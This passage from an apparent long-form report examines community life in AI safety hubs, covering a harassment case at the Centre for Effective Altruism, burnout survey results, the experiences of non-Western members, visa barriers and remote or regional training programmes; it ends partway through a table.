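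Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), a reply from a journalist who belongs to the movement, called the stories horrifying but said they were hard to act on because the community is loose-knit, has no obvious hierarchy, and is only partly under the Centre's authority. Nobody can dismiss the host of a private dinner for harassment the way a company can dismiss a manager.

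Other women gave different accounts. One replied to the earlier forum post that she hadn't experienced this hostility in effective altruism, though she had heard that work and private life overlapped especially closely in the Bay Area. Another knew of several cases of harassment in the movement, but also of cases at her former university, her former church and her workplace. A woman starting a career in AI alignment wrote that she had felt unsafe in Silicon Valley and had since found a welcoming research community in another city. She stayed in AI research, but a survey of people working in the Bay Area would not include her.

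Similar complaints come from the wider technology industry. Tech Times UK's *Woman Climbed Gate to Escape Notorious AI Hacker House* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of complaints about group homes for people in AI, though these were start-up houses, not AI safety ones. *Private List Warns Woman of "Over a Hundred" Allegedly Predatory Men* (Landymore, 2026) describes a closely guarded list that women in Silicon Valley share. The list can warn only those who know someone who has it, so it probably doesn't reach women who have just arrived.

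### A complaint at the Centre for Effective Altruism

The best documented case happened at work. In November 2024 a colleague of Frances Lorenz, who helped run EA Global, sent a document to five people at the Centre, including HR and the chief executive. It contained a sexualised description of an assault Lorenz had suffered outside work, and mentioned that he had twice asked her out. Lorenz writes in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (2026) that at least 11 of the Centre's roughly 50 staff eventually had access to it. She found out only because one of them told her, despite being afraid of getting into trouble for it. As Lorenz understood it, the community health team tried to step in, but the Centre told it to leave the matter to HR.

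Nothing happened for nine months, until Lorenz filed a complaint herself. In October 2025 outside lawyers concluded that the document was harassment. The Centre then proposed a no-contact order between two people who worked in the same office, and suggested separate walking routes and mealtimes. It would still have invited both of them to staff retreats and to EA Global, which Lorenz was paid to organise. She resigned and appealed to the board.

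A second outside investigator found that the colleague's conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act, and that the Centre had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. According to Lorenz, the investigator saw no evidence that managers had recognised the conduct as harassment and ignored it. The Centre had told him that its staff valued candour and were unusually open with their managers, but he did not accept this as an excuse. He found it hard to see why none of the managers had realised that the contents were too private to pass around.

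The chief executive apologised publicly and counted himself among those who had failed to act. He said the document had reached HR as a complaint about another colleague's behaviour, and managers had concentrated on handling it confidentially. Readers replied that the man had already sent the document to people outside HR. The chief executive also wrote that the law limited what he could share.

By the time the appeal ended, the colleague had left, and the Centre had hired an experienced HR manager and introduced a policy on "professional and personal interactions". It also reached a settlement with Lorenz that left her free to write about the case. She had already told a board member that she planned to, and says she can't know whether that changed the outcome. She found the new policy confused. The Centre had already rewritten its anti-harassment policy after mishandling an earlier case,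 so she doubted that another policy was what it needed.

The two findings of harassment are much stronger evidence than most of what people say about the field's social life, though they concern one organisation. Lorenz lost a job over the case but did not have to leave the field, and she now manages events for FAR.AI.

### Collecting reports

In October 2026 Lorenz and two others began asking people in AI safety to report harassment and discrimination. One of the two runs events at Coefficient Giving, and the other is a doctoral student at Berkeley who had sat in on Lorenz's calls with the Centre. All three are volunteering in a personal capacity. They want to recommend policies to organisations in the field and persuade funders, including Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, to require the groups they fund to meet minimum standards.

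*Discrimination in AI safety* (Lorenz, 2026) explains how people can report incidents to a team of three. They fill in a form and then describe the incident in a 30-minute call. They can report something that happened to them, that they saw, or that they have evidence of. They must identify themselves to the team member they talk to, but can stay anonymous to the other two. The team passes nothing on without permission, unless it learns of an imminent threat to someone's safety, and people can change their minds later.

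This should produce a much better record of how organisations respond to complaints. It can't show how common problems are, because people with nothing to report have no reason to book a call. The team also isn't fully independent of the field. Someone with a complaint about Coefficient Giving may hesitate to take it to a team that includes a Coefficient Giving employee, even though callers can choose whom they speak to. The team hopes to add one or two people for callers who would rather not talk to any of the current three.

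### Do sexual events put pressure on women's careers?

In November 2026 several news outlets argued over private sex parties in the Bay Area that some AI company employees attend. In *'Horrifying'*, a Washington Free Beacon report, Sibarium (2026) alleged that the parties attract a disproportionate number of people from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that some women felt pressured to attend. Critics quoted in the report called this professional pressure. Sibarium also conceded that it is hard to know what share of the guests work in AI.

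Two days later, in Reason's *AI orgy gossip gets packaged as #MeToo* (2026), Elizabeth Nolan Brown found no evidence in that report that anyone at the companies, including leaders, had pressed female employees to go, or that people discussed the parties openly at work. Brown thought the talk of careers was mainly meant to make gossip look like serious news, and would avoid any such party where colleagues might turn up.

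Brown's objection is a good answer to the charge against employers. But women could feel pressure even without an employer's involvement if guests at the parties gave one another jobs, introductions or funding. Staying away would then put a woman at a disadvantage. Missing a weekly poker game with the same people would do the same, but far more people have good reasons to avoid a sex party. Nobody has shown that this happens. Showing it would require finding a job or grant that began at one of these events, or a woman who lost one by declining to go. The project collecting reports might hear of such a case, since callers can ask it to share an incident without naming them.

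People were already arguing about this in 2024. In *CNC, LSD, and AGI*, Joseph (2024) explains that a widely read post about the parties was meant to draw attention to San Francisco's AI culture and how it affects AI development, not to shame anyone for their private life. Joseph had spent several months in the city and did not feel safe publishing until reaching Montreal.

### Never leaving work

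Living among colleagues can also wear people out even when everybody behaves well. At the Generator Residency in Berkeley in 2026, one resident arrived with many contacts in AI safety and was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field. The resident burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. Another participant, who told the story, didn't think the workload alone explained it. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and being surrounded by colleagues made that harder. A senior programme manager suggested another cause: people who believe they are helping to prevent a catastrophe find it hard to justify a weekend off.

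Some figures exist for people in this kind of work. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes psychological tools, surveyed about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, reports the results:

| Problem or effect | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
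| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Problems at least moderately reduced their effectiveness | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |

The median respondent had six different problems, but few seemed to have a clinical disorder. Most were still functioning and mainly struggled to rest, stay motivated and set limits.

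These figures probably overstate how common the problems are. The invitation said that the survey was about psychological challenges, which would attract people who had them. Greenberg, who founded Clearer Thinking, told 80,000 Hours that about 60 to 110 people answered each question. Even if 80 people had been a random sample, the true figure for difficulty switching off could easily be anywhere from 58% to 78%. The survey also covered several causes, and the published results don't separate people in hubs such as Berkeley from people elsewhere, so we can't tell from them whether living in a hub makes anything worse.

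AI safety may simply have the usual problems of ambitious young people in competitive work. People in other demanding jobs have similar complaints. A reader who looked for comparisons with the help of an AI model found that 78% of early-career academics ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns, and that 42% often felt like impostors, though the questions were too different for an exact comparison. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) summed up the previous year's survey of technology workers as "burned out, but optimistic".

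It would still be worth finding out whether the hubs add to them. Fellowships count how many people take jobs in the field, so someone who leaves exhausted after six months still counts as a success. MATS could make a rough but useful comparison by asking its former fellows in Berkeley and London whom they live with and whether they have thought of quitting, then asking those who worked remotely the same questions.

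### What to keep and what to change

Most people in the hubs don't want to give up living close to one another. The Centre's liaison mentions the pleasure of having a partner who understands one's work before listing the complications. Closeness also makes work faster. A researcher can show a trusted housemate a half-finished result at breakfast and learn that morning that it is wrong. A stranger might take a week to reply and be too polite to point out the mistake.

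It even helped Lorenz. A colleague told her about the document, which she would never have learned of through the formal process. A friend joined her calls with the Centre, and a senior man in the community contacted the chief executive on her behalf. Someone who had joined the Centre a month earlier and knew nobody might never have heard of the document.

Minimum standards set by funders would help people who lack such friends. A few funders pay for much of the field's nonprofit work, so a condition attached to their grants would apply to dozens of small organisations that have no HR staff. It would not apply to the big AI companies, which don't depend on grants, or to what happens in people's homes. Funders would do better to require particular actions than to require only that every grantee have a policy, since the Centre had one. They could require grantees to bring in an outside investigator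 when a complaint concerns senior staff, and to tell people within a set number of days when a document like the one about Lorenz turns up.

Another weakness is that the Centre employs the liaison who passes on anonymous criticism for people worried about their jobs. The service is useful, but one forum reader suggested putting more distance between the Centre and whoever receives reports. An outside body could at least hear complaints that an employer would prefer to handle itself. However, it couldn't discipline anyone, and in an office of 50 people a few details can easily reveal who complained.

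Some people stay silent because they fear a defamation suit. A lawyer on the forum proposed promising to pay the legal costs of selected people who want to speak publicly. The lawyer expected that few of the people they accused would sue someone whose defence was already paid for. So the promise might cost little, at least in the United States. It could cost more in London, because British law protects speakers less.

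Individuals can protect themselves too. Another reader recommended making friends outside the field, saving enough to be able to quit, and not dating likely future colleagues. This is sensible, but saving is hard for someone paying Berkeley rent on a junior salary, who is also more likely to need the money.

The simplest change is probably to hold meetings outside people's homes. A group that meets in a researcher's living room could move to an office or a library, where a newcomer can talk about work without being anyone's guest and go home when the meeting ends. The group would have to pay for the room, and would lose the conversations people have while washing up. It could still keep the dinners, provided the hosts also advertise any jobs they mention there.

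## How do people from other cultures experience these norms?

In 2024 Yi-Yang, a Chinese member of the effective altruism movement from South-East Asia, published interviews with 21 people who had spent most of their lives outside the West. Nine had lived mainly in South-East Asia, five in East Asia, four in South Asia, two in Africa and one in South America. Nine of the 21 had since moved to northern Europe or North America. *Non-Western EAs’ perception of cross cultural interactions they had with Western EAs* covers the whole movement, though several accounts concern AI safety. Yi-Yang identifies the interviewees only by letter, so readers can't compare one region with another.

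Nineteen of them said almost all their dealings with Westerners in the movement had been neutral or positive. Seventeen also recalled something unpleasant, such as a Westerner talking down to them, or something they had done to fit in, such as changing their accent. Of the fourteen who compared the movement with other places they knew, seven found it about the same, five better and two worse.

Some of the clearest complaints were about social life. N worked with Westerners every day and got on very well with them, but found it extremely hard to fit in at a hub. J couldn't get to know people in a hub because they already had tight cliques, and couldn't relate to the games they organised. K had neutral or good experiences at conferences and at work but mixed ones at social events, and left one afterparty early because nobody seemed interested in talking. These are only three people, and Yi-Yang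 doesn't name the hubs. But if introductions happen at dinners and parties, someone who gets on well with colleagues can still miss out on those introductions.

A Chinese reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, who had lived in the West for about half their life, described the same problem. Gossip and job openings circulate on hikes, at house parties and over games of Dungeons & Dragons, so people who don't enjoy these find it harder to get ahead. The reader also found the movement's mostly white and male crowd exhausting, because people argued, sounded too sure of themselves and listened mainly to reply. Even so, the reader worried more about how similar members were in class, age and education.

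### Three who moved and one who stayed

In *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety*, a Russian-speaking editor describes moving to the United States after fifteen years in Russian-language media. Programmes seemed designed for someone young, academic, English-speaking and free to relocate, though they weren't exactly closed to the editor. The editor had to study, write and network alongside paid work, and rest, health and relationships suffered. A few years later the editor is still in the country and builds small public tools for testing AI models, but mentions no job in the field.

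A South African moved to the United States for university in 2016, then stayed and worked for the movement's organisations. About seven years later, this person wrote about feeling guilty over how much those organisations had spent on the move, since a graduate from Boston could have done the same work without flights or a visa. A reader replied that employers had presumably hired the best person they could get, and that someone who starts further behind and catches up is probably improving faster than the others.

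Zifan Wang, an AI researcher at Meta, had studied and worked in the United States for about seven years when he went to China to see family and friends. American officials then refused him the visa stamp he needed to return, according to NDTV's *Unexpected And Crazy*. He moved from San Francisco to London to continue his work, and said he looked forward to meeting people working on AI safety there.

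*The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* is an account by someone who stayed in Ibadan, Nigeria, and deals with the hubs from there. The writer helps run courses on AI governance and builds language tools for Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin speakers. People in the field often respond to hearing about this work with a "polite pause", as if wondering whether it counts as AI safety. The writer reports almost no funding for it, and says that most of the few Africans in the field do their safety work alongside other jobs.

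### Do people from elsewhere feel welcome?

*Evidence of Poor Cross-Cultural Interactions in the EA community* (Yi-Yang, 2024) reports survey results alongside the interviews. After the 2023 EA Global conferences, attendees rated their agreement that the event was a place where they felt welcome. Westerners averaged 4.54 out of 5 and non-Westerners 4.30. In the 2022 survey of the whole EA movement, however, non-Westerners scored slightly better than Westerners on three related measures, though none measured exactly belonging. Yi-Yang doesn't say how many people answered either survey, so we can't tell whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

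The categories are also rough. Yi-Yang sorted people by nationality, country of residence and race, and counted only white and mixed-race people as Western. One reader, Ben Millwood, found it odd that a Black American would not count as a Westerner. Somebody from Lisbon or Milan who works in a second language counts as Western, so we learn little about continental Europeans from the comparison.

David Moss, who had published another of the survey results, raised a more basic objection. He said that Westerners get ignored at parties too, so we need to know whether it happens to non-Westerners more often or more severely. Yi-Yang replied that most of the interviewees who made a comparison found effective altruism no worse than other places. This is reassuring about effective altruism, but it doesn't answer Moss, who was asking how non-Westerners' experiences compare with Westerners'.

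The interviews and surveys provide little information about people who left. Yi-Yang acknowledged that those with the worst experiences may already have gone, and recommended finding and interviewing people who had once been very involved. The conference scores leave out even more people, because those whose visas didn't arrive never got a feedback form. Yi-Yang concluded that bad interactions were probably a common but minor problem for most non-Westerners, which seems fair for those who are still involved.

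### Manners and language

V, another interviewee, watched an audience visibly ignore a speaker and then listen to somebody who paraphrased the same points. V thought the points were good and suspected that the audience ignored the speaker because of their English or social skills, or at worst because people didn't want to listen to the accent. Lessons might help if the English was unclear, but the speaker can do nothing about an audience that dislikes their accent.

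Unfamiliar manners, a second language, money and visas can all keep the same person out, and they are easy to mistake for one another. The Russian-speaking editor argues that removing one barrier often achieves little because the others remain. Suppose someone has an independent 50% chance of getting past each of the four. Their chance of getting past them all is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and a grant that removes the money problem raises it only to 12.5%. These numbers are invented, and real barriers aren't independent, since people with more money also find it easier to get visas.

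Norms that cause trouble for people from other cultures include asking strangers for help, contradicting senior people and promoting oneself. L argued less with Westerners than with other people, and thought this was wrong. X felt pressure to sound clever in front of Westerners. Some of B's friends adopted the movement's jargon in a way that didn't sound genuine. *My personal takeaways from EAGxLatAm* reports that Latin American students said they felt "worth very little in EA" without a master's degree or doctorate from abroad. Someone who believes that is unlikely to ask a research lead in Berkeley for a half-hour meeting.

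But some people find the hubs' manners easier than those at home. A Spanish-speaking organiser wrote that it was a relief to be among people who cared more about what someone said than how they said it. The organiser also found the movement less hierarchical than many universities in poorer countries, and had never suffered for complaining about a social situation. T felt much more comfortable in the movement than in Western academia, and H found it easier than academic settings where people cared more about their own standing.

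Working in a second language is tiring even for people who do it well. H speaks better English with Westerners but has to concentrate harder. M felt pressure to use AI tools to find more impressive words. In one discussion M attended, somebody asked the native speakers to talk louder and more slowly, and they did for a while, then went back to their usual speed. Switching to a colleague's first language can also be unhelpful, even when it is kindly meant. The Spanish-speaking organiser sometimes insisted on English at work, to gain fluency and get feedback, but English speakers kept replying in Spanish because they wanted to practise it.

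The Russian-speaking editor also warns that a difference in style can look like a fault in reasoning. People in the hubs like others to state their assumptions and say how sure they are. In some other traditions, people show authority by combining the material into a single account and expressing few doubts. A reader in Berkeley may mistake this for overconfidence, and may mistake an unusual phrase translated from Russian for a vague idea. The editor values the hubs' habits but calls them a local dialect of good reasoning. This comparison is useful because it suggests that newcomers can learn the habits and that interviewers can make allowances for people who reason well in a different style.

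### Money and visas

A lack of money can keep people from attending events in their own country. EA Nigeria said travel costs were the main barrier for some applicants to a conference it was organising. It accepted applicants it couldn't fund, but confirmed their places only if they could pay their own way.

International travel adds the cost of a visa. According to *Citizenship privilege harms science*, a tourist visa costs people from sub-Saharan Africa $52 on average, or three weeks' work for an average earner there. South Asians pay almost $59, or two weeks' work, and western Europeans less than $18. Some countries also ask to see months of bank statements. Visa and grant applications can delay each other. Somebody who asked for advice in the forum thread *EA Global London 2025* needed to apply for a visa at once but couldn't travel without a grant, and the organisers hadn't yet decided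 on the grant.

Even people who can pay may not get a visa. Devex's *How visa laws hamper development work and what to do about it* reports that 9% of academics from Europe and North America have visa problems, compared with 33% from Africa and 40% from Asia. Fortune (2019) reported that more than half of the African invitees to a 2018 workshop for Black AI researchers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference held in Montreal, missed the workshop because officials delayed or refused their visas.

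Invited experts can be refused entry too. Before a midwifery summit in Lisbon, European officials denied visas to at least 20 key speakers from Africa and Asia, according to Citizen Digital's *African, Asian experts denied EU visas for major midwives summit*. Harriet Akello, a midwifery director in Uganda, had applied more than a month earlier but was refused at the last minute.

A long wait for a visa can keep someone out of a fellowship just as a refusal would. In *Emre Kaplan's quick takes*, Kaplan reports that as a Turkish citizen he had to wait 16 months for an American visa appointment and couldn't get one at all for several European countries, while Britain took only a few weeks. Applications for MATS's summer 2026 programme closed on 18 January, and the fellows started in June. Waiting times vary by country and type of visa, but someone who requested an appointment at the deadline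 and faced Kaplan's wait would have had it in May 2027. MATS offered London as a fallback for fellows who couldn't get an American visa, according to the listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*. This is an advantage of having two hubs, though most of that summer's mentors were in Berkeley.

American immigration policy keeps changing. In June 2025 the government restricted entry for citizens of 19 countries. The University of California, San Francisco, could no longer host people from 12 of them unless an exemption applied, according to UCSF's *U.S. Travel and Visa Restrictions for 19 Countries* (2025). Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that a federal judge later blocked the $100,000 charge on some H-1B applications, and that the government has since proposed one of $103,265. The government also wants to abolish the 60-day period in which foreign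 workers can stay in the country after losing a job. Without it, they would risk even more by complaining about a manager.

Well-known researchers can't rely on their reputation. Wang held an O-1, the American visa for people of "extraordinary ability", when officials turned him back. *Denials Soar for 'Extraordinary Ability' Visa Program* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that refusals have also risen sharply for the separate scheme that offers such people permanent residence. In October 2026 Anthropic, which had won approval for 219 H-1B workers since the 2021 fiscal year, warned investors that the government might take action against its employees' visas because of the company's views on AI regulation. Companies list many risks that never materialise, but applicants might still consider this one when choosing an employer.

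### Drink, food, family and shared rooms

There is little evidence in the interviews that alcohol keeps outsiders away. The one interviewee who mentioned pressure to drink liked how little of it there was, and K counted an unexpected invitation to go for a drink among their good memories. Late parties are probably a bigger problem than the alcohol served at them, because a parent with a child to put to bed can't go to an after-hours office party.

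Food caused small frictions. Many people in the movement are vegan, but the Chinese reader on the forum did not want to become vegan because that would mean giving up dishes from home. T used to avoid eating food from home around other people because people had made fun of it, but avoided it less in the movement than elsewhere.

None of the complaints Yi-Yang counted was about religion, but this is weak evidence that religion causes no trouble, because Yi-Yang didn't ask about it and devout people may not have joined in the first place. People in Berkeley often seem to agree that humanity should use technology to transform itself. "William", who is profiled in *The Seeker's Game*, the 2023 collection of portraits from Berkeley, rejected that vision but didn't argue loudly against it, partly because he feared that nobody would take him seriously. He gave no religious reason, but a practising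 Muslim or Catholic with similar doubts might keep quiet too.

P heard somebody talk about polyamory as if everyone ought to try it, and worried that this would put newcomers off. An introduction to the Bay Area community says that many members have more than one partner and advises anyone romantically interested in somebody to "just ask". This advice is clear to people used to such questions. But someone from a place where asking a colleague directly about their love life would be shocking may not realise that the question can be sincere, or that they can say no.

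Religion, modesty or a spouse's objections could also rule out sharing a bedroom to save money for some people, although no interviewee complained about sharing. At the 2022 prices given earlier, somebody who needed a private room near downtown Berkeley would have paid $400 to $900 a month more than somebody who shared.

Family duties take time as well as money. The Russian-speaking editor points out that mid-career people often have dependants and a mortgage, and can't treat a career change as a long student project. Wang lost his base in San Francisco after an ordinary family visit. A foreign researcher who hears of his case may decide not to go home for a parent's birthday, a choice that colleagues with American passports don't have to make.

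### Two papers from 2026

In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), three graduate students at American universities, describe feeling like outsiders in AI research. They used autoethnography, a method in which researchers analyse their own experience. Over six months they recorded 16 hours of discussion and looked for themes in their notes. In one episode, an introductory data science class used medical records to predict insurance risk. The assignment told students to delete the records of people who differed too much from the norm, and the three realised that they belonged to the groups they were deleting. An ethics question invited them to reflect on this, but a program marked the work and they had to delete the records anyway.

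The paper gives a convincing account of how someone can have an objection and nowhere to raise it. It can't show how common the feeling is, since its three writers are also its only subjects. They write in one collective voice, so readers can't tell what happened to whom, and they describe university courses and laboratories, not the safety hubs. They found an academic community where they felt able to speak, which suggests that the problem lies more with particular groups than with the whole field.

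In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities or made race its main subject. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro argue that the field treats some people's suffering as a catastrophe and Black people's as mere bias.

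This result comes partly from their definitions. Each paper could have only one main label, and they defined ethics to include discrimination and safety to cover dangers such as misuse and loss of control, so a paper mainly about racism would normally count as ethics. It is more telling that so few safety papers mentioned race even in passing, though an abstract leaves out most of what a paper says. The count also doesn't measure how colleagues treat one another, so it can't show whether Black researchers at Constellation feel at home or soon leave.

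### Who should adapt?

People disagree about what to do, partly because they have different barriers in mind.

Some people advise newcomers to learn the customs. *About going to a hub* warns visitors that some of the social dynamics are unusual, and that people may talk frankly about whether somebody is talented enough for a project, even if the idea is good. A warning like this is easy to give and can prevent a lot of hurt, but it helps only people who can get into these social circles. *What’s the theory of change of “Come to the bay over the summer!”?* (2022) praised the benefits of visiting, but a note added a year later said that people might not benefit if they had no easy way into the Berkeley scene and weren't very outgoing.

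Others want the hubs to change. The Spanish-speaking organiser suggested asking people which language they prefer, speaking more slowly and holding one EA Global a year somewhere with easier visas, perhaps in Mexico City or India. Small changes can work. X remembered two Westerners who noticed they were dominating a discussion and talked less so that X could join in. Since the native speakers in M's discussion soon forgot to slow down, it may help to have someone remind them. Joseph Lemien, commenting on Yi-Yang's evidence, suggested sending attendees a page on local customs before a conference abroad, but didn't expect most people to learn much about a country before visiting it.

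Efforts to address this problem could go too far. R wished that people in the movement worried less about causing offence, and M wanted to get into more programmes but not as a token. Yi-Yang supported sensible, cheap measures but wouldn't make the problem a high priority for organisations.

Changing social norms in Berkeley wouldn't help people who can't get a visa, which is one argument for building institutions elsewhere. In *Young African researchers working on AI*, ASH Nigeria says it plans a network of African AI safety hubs and is talking to organisers in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes field-building in Argentina, regulation in Brazil and research in Mexico. *Dorms for AI Safety* proposes programmes at Chinese universities, partly because students from poorer countries could get visas more easily.

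The South African writer came to doubt that this is the best use of limited money. Flights to conferences in Britain or the United States often cost about four times as much for attendees from South Africa or India as for local ones. The writer also thought the movement should concentrate on people likely to have the most influence, many of whom live near the existing hubs. The organiser of an AI safety event told V more bluntly that the global south wasn't very important for AI safety. V thought the view could be reasonable but disliked how the organiser put it.

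Readers of the South African's post replied that money goes further in poorer countries and that local people know things outsiders don't. One worried that a privileged group with a lot of power could unintentionally serve its own interests. The writer in Ibadan adds that governments with weak regulators are already using AI, so somebody there needs to understand its dangers. These are good reasons to fund local work, but only if local organisations can do something better than Berkeley can. A sceptical 2023 post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, described Chinese forums made up mostly of expatriates and people outside China, who repeated Western ideas in English.

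Regional groups may also exist without people in the hubs noticing. When the Ibadan writer complained of having almost no community, a reader listed several African organisations, including the ILINA Program and a hub at the University of Cape Town. The writer already knew of those two but not of a new centre on the list, and concluded that the work was livelier than it looked from outside.

### A delegation from Beijing

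Organisations in different regions can also deal with one another directly, without anyone relocating. In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI, an AI safety group in Beijing, briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the group also held meetings in New York and Washington and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia.

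Unlike a newcomer at a party, the visitors knew things their hosts wanted to know, so they didn't need to share their hosts' taste in games. Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, said the Americans were especially interested in whether China would slow its AI development if the United States did, and in how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

D, one of Yi-Yang's interviewees, had sensed a similar doubt. From small cues in language and manner, D suspected that Western researchers thought their Chinese colleagues worked on safety to get publications and didn't really care about it. Concordia's staff could answer the question because they heard it directly, but nobody said it openly to D, who therefore couldn't reply.

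The available account comes mainly from Concordia's leaders and doesn't cover whether the meetings changed anyone's plans. Such visits also require an established organisation and permission to enter the country. A briefing in San Francisco doesn't give a student in Chengdu a mentor, though Concordia's staff could now recommend the student to people they know in San Francisco.

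## Can remote programmes and regional events replace living in a hub?

A student in Chengdu can find a mentor in San Francisco without an introduction through SPAR, a remote, part-time research programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for three months. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Participants work 5 to 20 hours a week, so many can keep a job or stay at university.

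Newcomers can join SPAR without paying rent in a hub or getting a visa, but getting accepted is harder, because the remote format doesn't give mentors more time. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. That is roughly one application in eleven, compared with one in eighteen at MATS, where most fellows work in Berkeley or London.

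Knowing somebody brings three kinds of help, and *news* is the easiest to get from a distance. Someone in Nairobi can read a job board as soon as someone in Berkeley can, although some jobs are never advertised. Newcomers can also learn a lot of *context* online. An *endorsement* is harder to get because somebody has to watch the newcomer work, and programmes differ widely in how long and how closely anyone does.

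### Courses and remote projects

More than 10,000 people have taken courses from BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge. Students read the field's main arguments and discuss them online in small groups. The courses cover much of the same ground as gergo's reading list and give students practice using the field's vocabulary. The group leader can later say that a student came prepared and argued well, but hasn't seen them do any research.

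BlueDot Impact now also runs in-person programmes, to give people "the context and connections needed to get started", and in 2026 it moved its headquarters to San Francisco. Its staff know online teaching well and evidently think it leaves something out, though they may also have moved to be near donors and recruits.

A SPAR mentor who has followed one person's project for three months can give the kind of endorsement that hiring managers trust. But a mentor who meets a newcomer for an hour a week has only about thirteen conversations to judge from, and probably won't see how the newcomer helps a colleague or copes when an experiment fails. The mentor also has fewer chances to recommend the newcomer. A mentor at Constellation might hear a team leader say over lunch that she needs an engineer and suggest someone, while a mentor working alone in Toronto has to wait until somebody asks.

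Kairos says that many training organisations have no good way to tell one another about promising people. It is building a database, Talent Commons, to share information about participants and job applicants who consent, and it hopes employers will search there first when hiring. A mentor's opinion could then reach many employers without the mentor having to meet them socially. But the database could also spread one lukewarm opinion to every employer at once, so it matters that candidates will be able to read and withdraw their own entries.

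The oldest programme of this kind is AI Safety Camp, which started in 2018 and now brings small teams together online. An Apollo Research employee, commenting under *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, said that the camp had got them into the field, that five colleagues were also alumni, and that no other formal programme could have done the same for them. Another former participant, writing under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, learned a lot there but got more out of MATS, which they pointed out is full-time as well as in person. Twelve weeks at 40 hours a week is 480 hours, while three months of SPAR at 10 hours a week is about 130, so participants would probably get less out of even a perfect remote programme with those hours.

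### A weekend in Bogotá

Apart Research, which is also mainly remote, looks for talent through hackathons. Teams have a weekend to research a question and write a report. The best can continue for four to six weeks in Apart's Studio, then four to six months in its Fellowship. According to *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025), one participant, Sami Jawhar, joined METR largely because of a hackathon project. The attraction for a stranger is that the judges can assess their work without having met them.

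In 2026 Apart ran a hackathon with 17 local sites across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. A political scientist who had never attended a hackathon organised the Bogotá site in six weeks, and describes it in *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*. The site had 179 applicants and 33 attendees, most of whom had never done AI safety research. Although the last day was also a national election day, 24 people were still working, and 12 stayed until five in the morning to finish their reports.

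Bogotá teams won two of the six prizes, but the judges had reserved three of the six for Latin America, so the scores are a fairer way to compare sites. Six of Bogotá's 11 projects scored in the top fifth of all 216 submissions, compared with three of 14 from Cape Town and two of 21 from New Delhi. The organiser believes that only Bogotá had expert mentors available all weekend, which may explain some of the difference. Bogotá's participants may also have been unusually keen, since they gave up an election weekend to write about AI safety.

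The site cost about $3,430, or $104 a person, including seven meals, and beds for people from other cities. The organiser was unpaid and considers their own time the real limit on what the group can do. Participants wanted to keep working afterwards, but the only person arranging anything for them had a full-time job.

Organisers can also start building relationships before a hackathon weekend. *Running two AI safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* describes talks that local organisers held in the preceding months so that beginners could meet people already working in the field. They chose topics that people in Mexico were already working on, mainly AI security and governance, which made it easier to find speakers.

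### Camps and conferences closer to home

A residential camp gives people more time together than a conference does. ML4Good (2026) advertised four camps in Britain and France for autumn 2026, each lasting nine days and taking about 20 people. Participants pay for their own travel, though some people from the region can get help. The organisers put the average cost of a camp at about €30,000, or €1,500 a participant. Over nine days of shared meals and coding exercises, the teachers can form an opinion of every participant, which few people can do at a conference.

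Kairos runs shorter workshops for about 30 people at a time. It calls them among the field's most effective ways to help newcomers, and the best way it knows to get people who have already heard the arguments to start working full-time. Kairos was hiring staff to run more workshops when it said this, but its opinion is still interesting because it built its reputation on cheap remote programmes.

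Regional conferences are good for news and first meetings. A Brazilian can go to an EAGx in Latin America without an American visa, and Tokyo has had a Technical AI Safety Conference since 2024. A small conference probably won't attract many employers, but those who come will have more time for each person. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) tried to measure how EAGx affects people by surveying attendees and non-attendees before and after the conferences, but only about 5% of the non-attendees replied, and they were probably already unusually interested in effective altruism.

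Cape Town has had a programme closer to MATS. From January to April 2026, AI Safety South Africa ran a fellowship on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together. Fellows had mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions, and research managers who helped with their projects and careers. The organisers wanted to offer a cheaper alternative to Britain and the United States, and one open to researchers who have trouble getting visas there, according to AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. The ten fellows came from eight countries, including Sudan, India and Brazil, and about 1% of applicants got in, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

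The table combines these figures with those from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* and an appeal for donations by AI Safety Camp.

| Programme | Applications | Participants | Cost | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 alignment course | 450 | 342 offered places | About £440 a student | Share working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37% |
| SPAR, latest round | 6,000 | Over 500 expected | – | About 80 full-time jobs, from all of Kairos's programmes |
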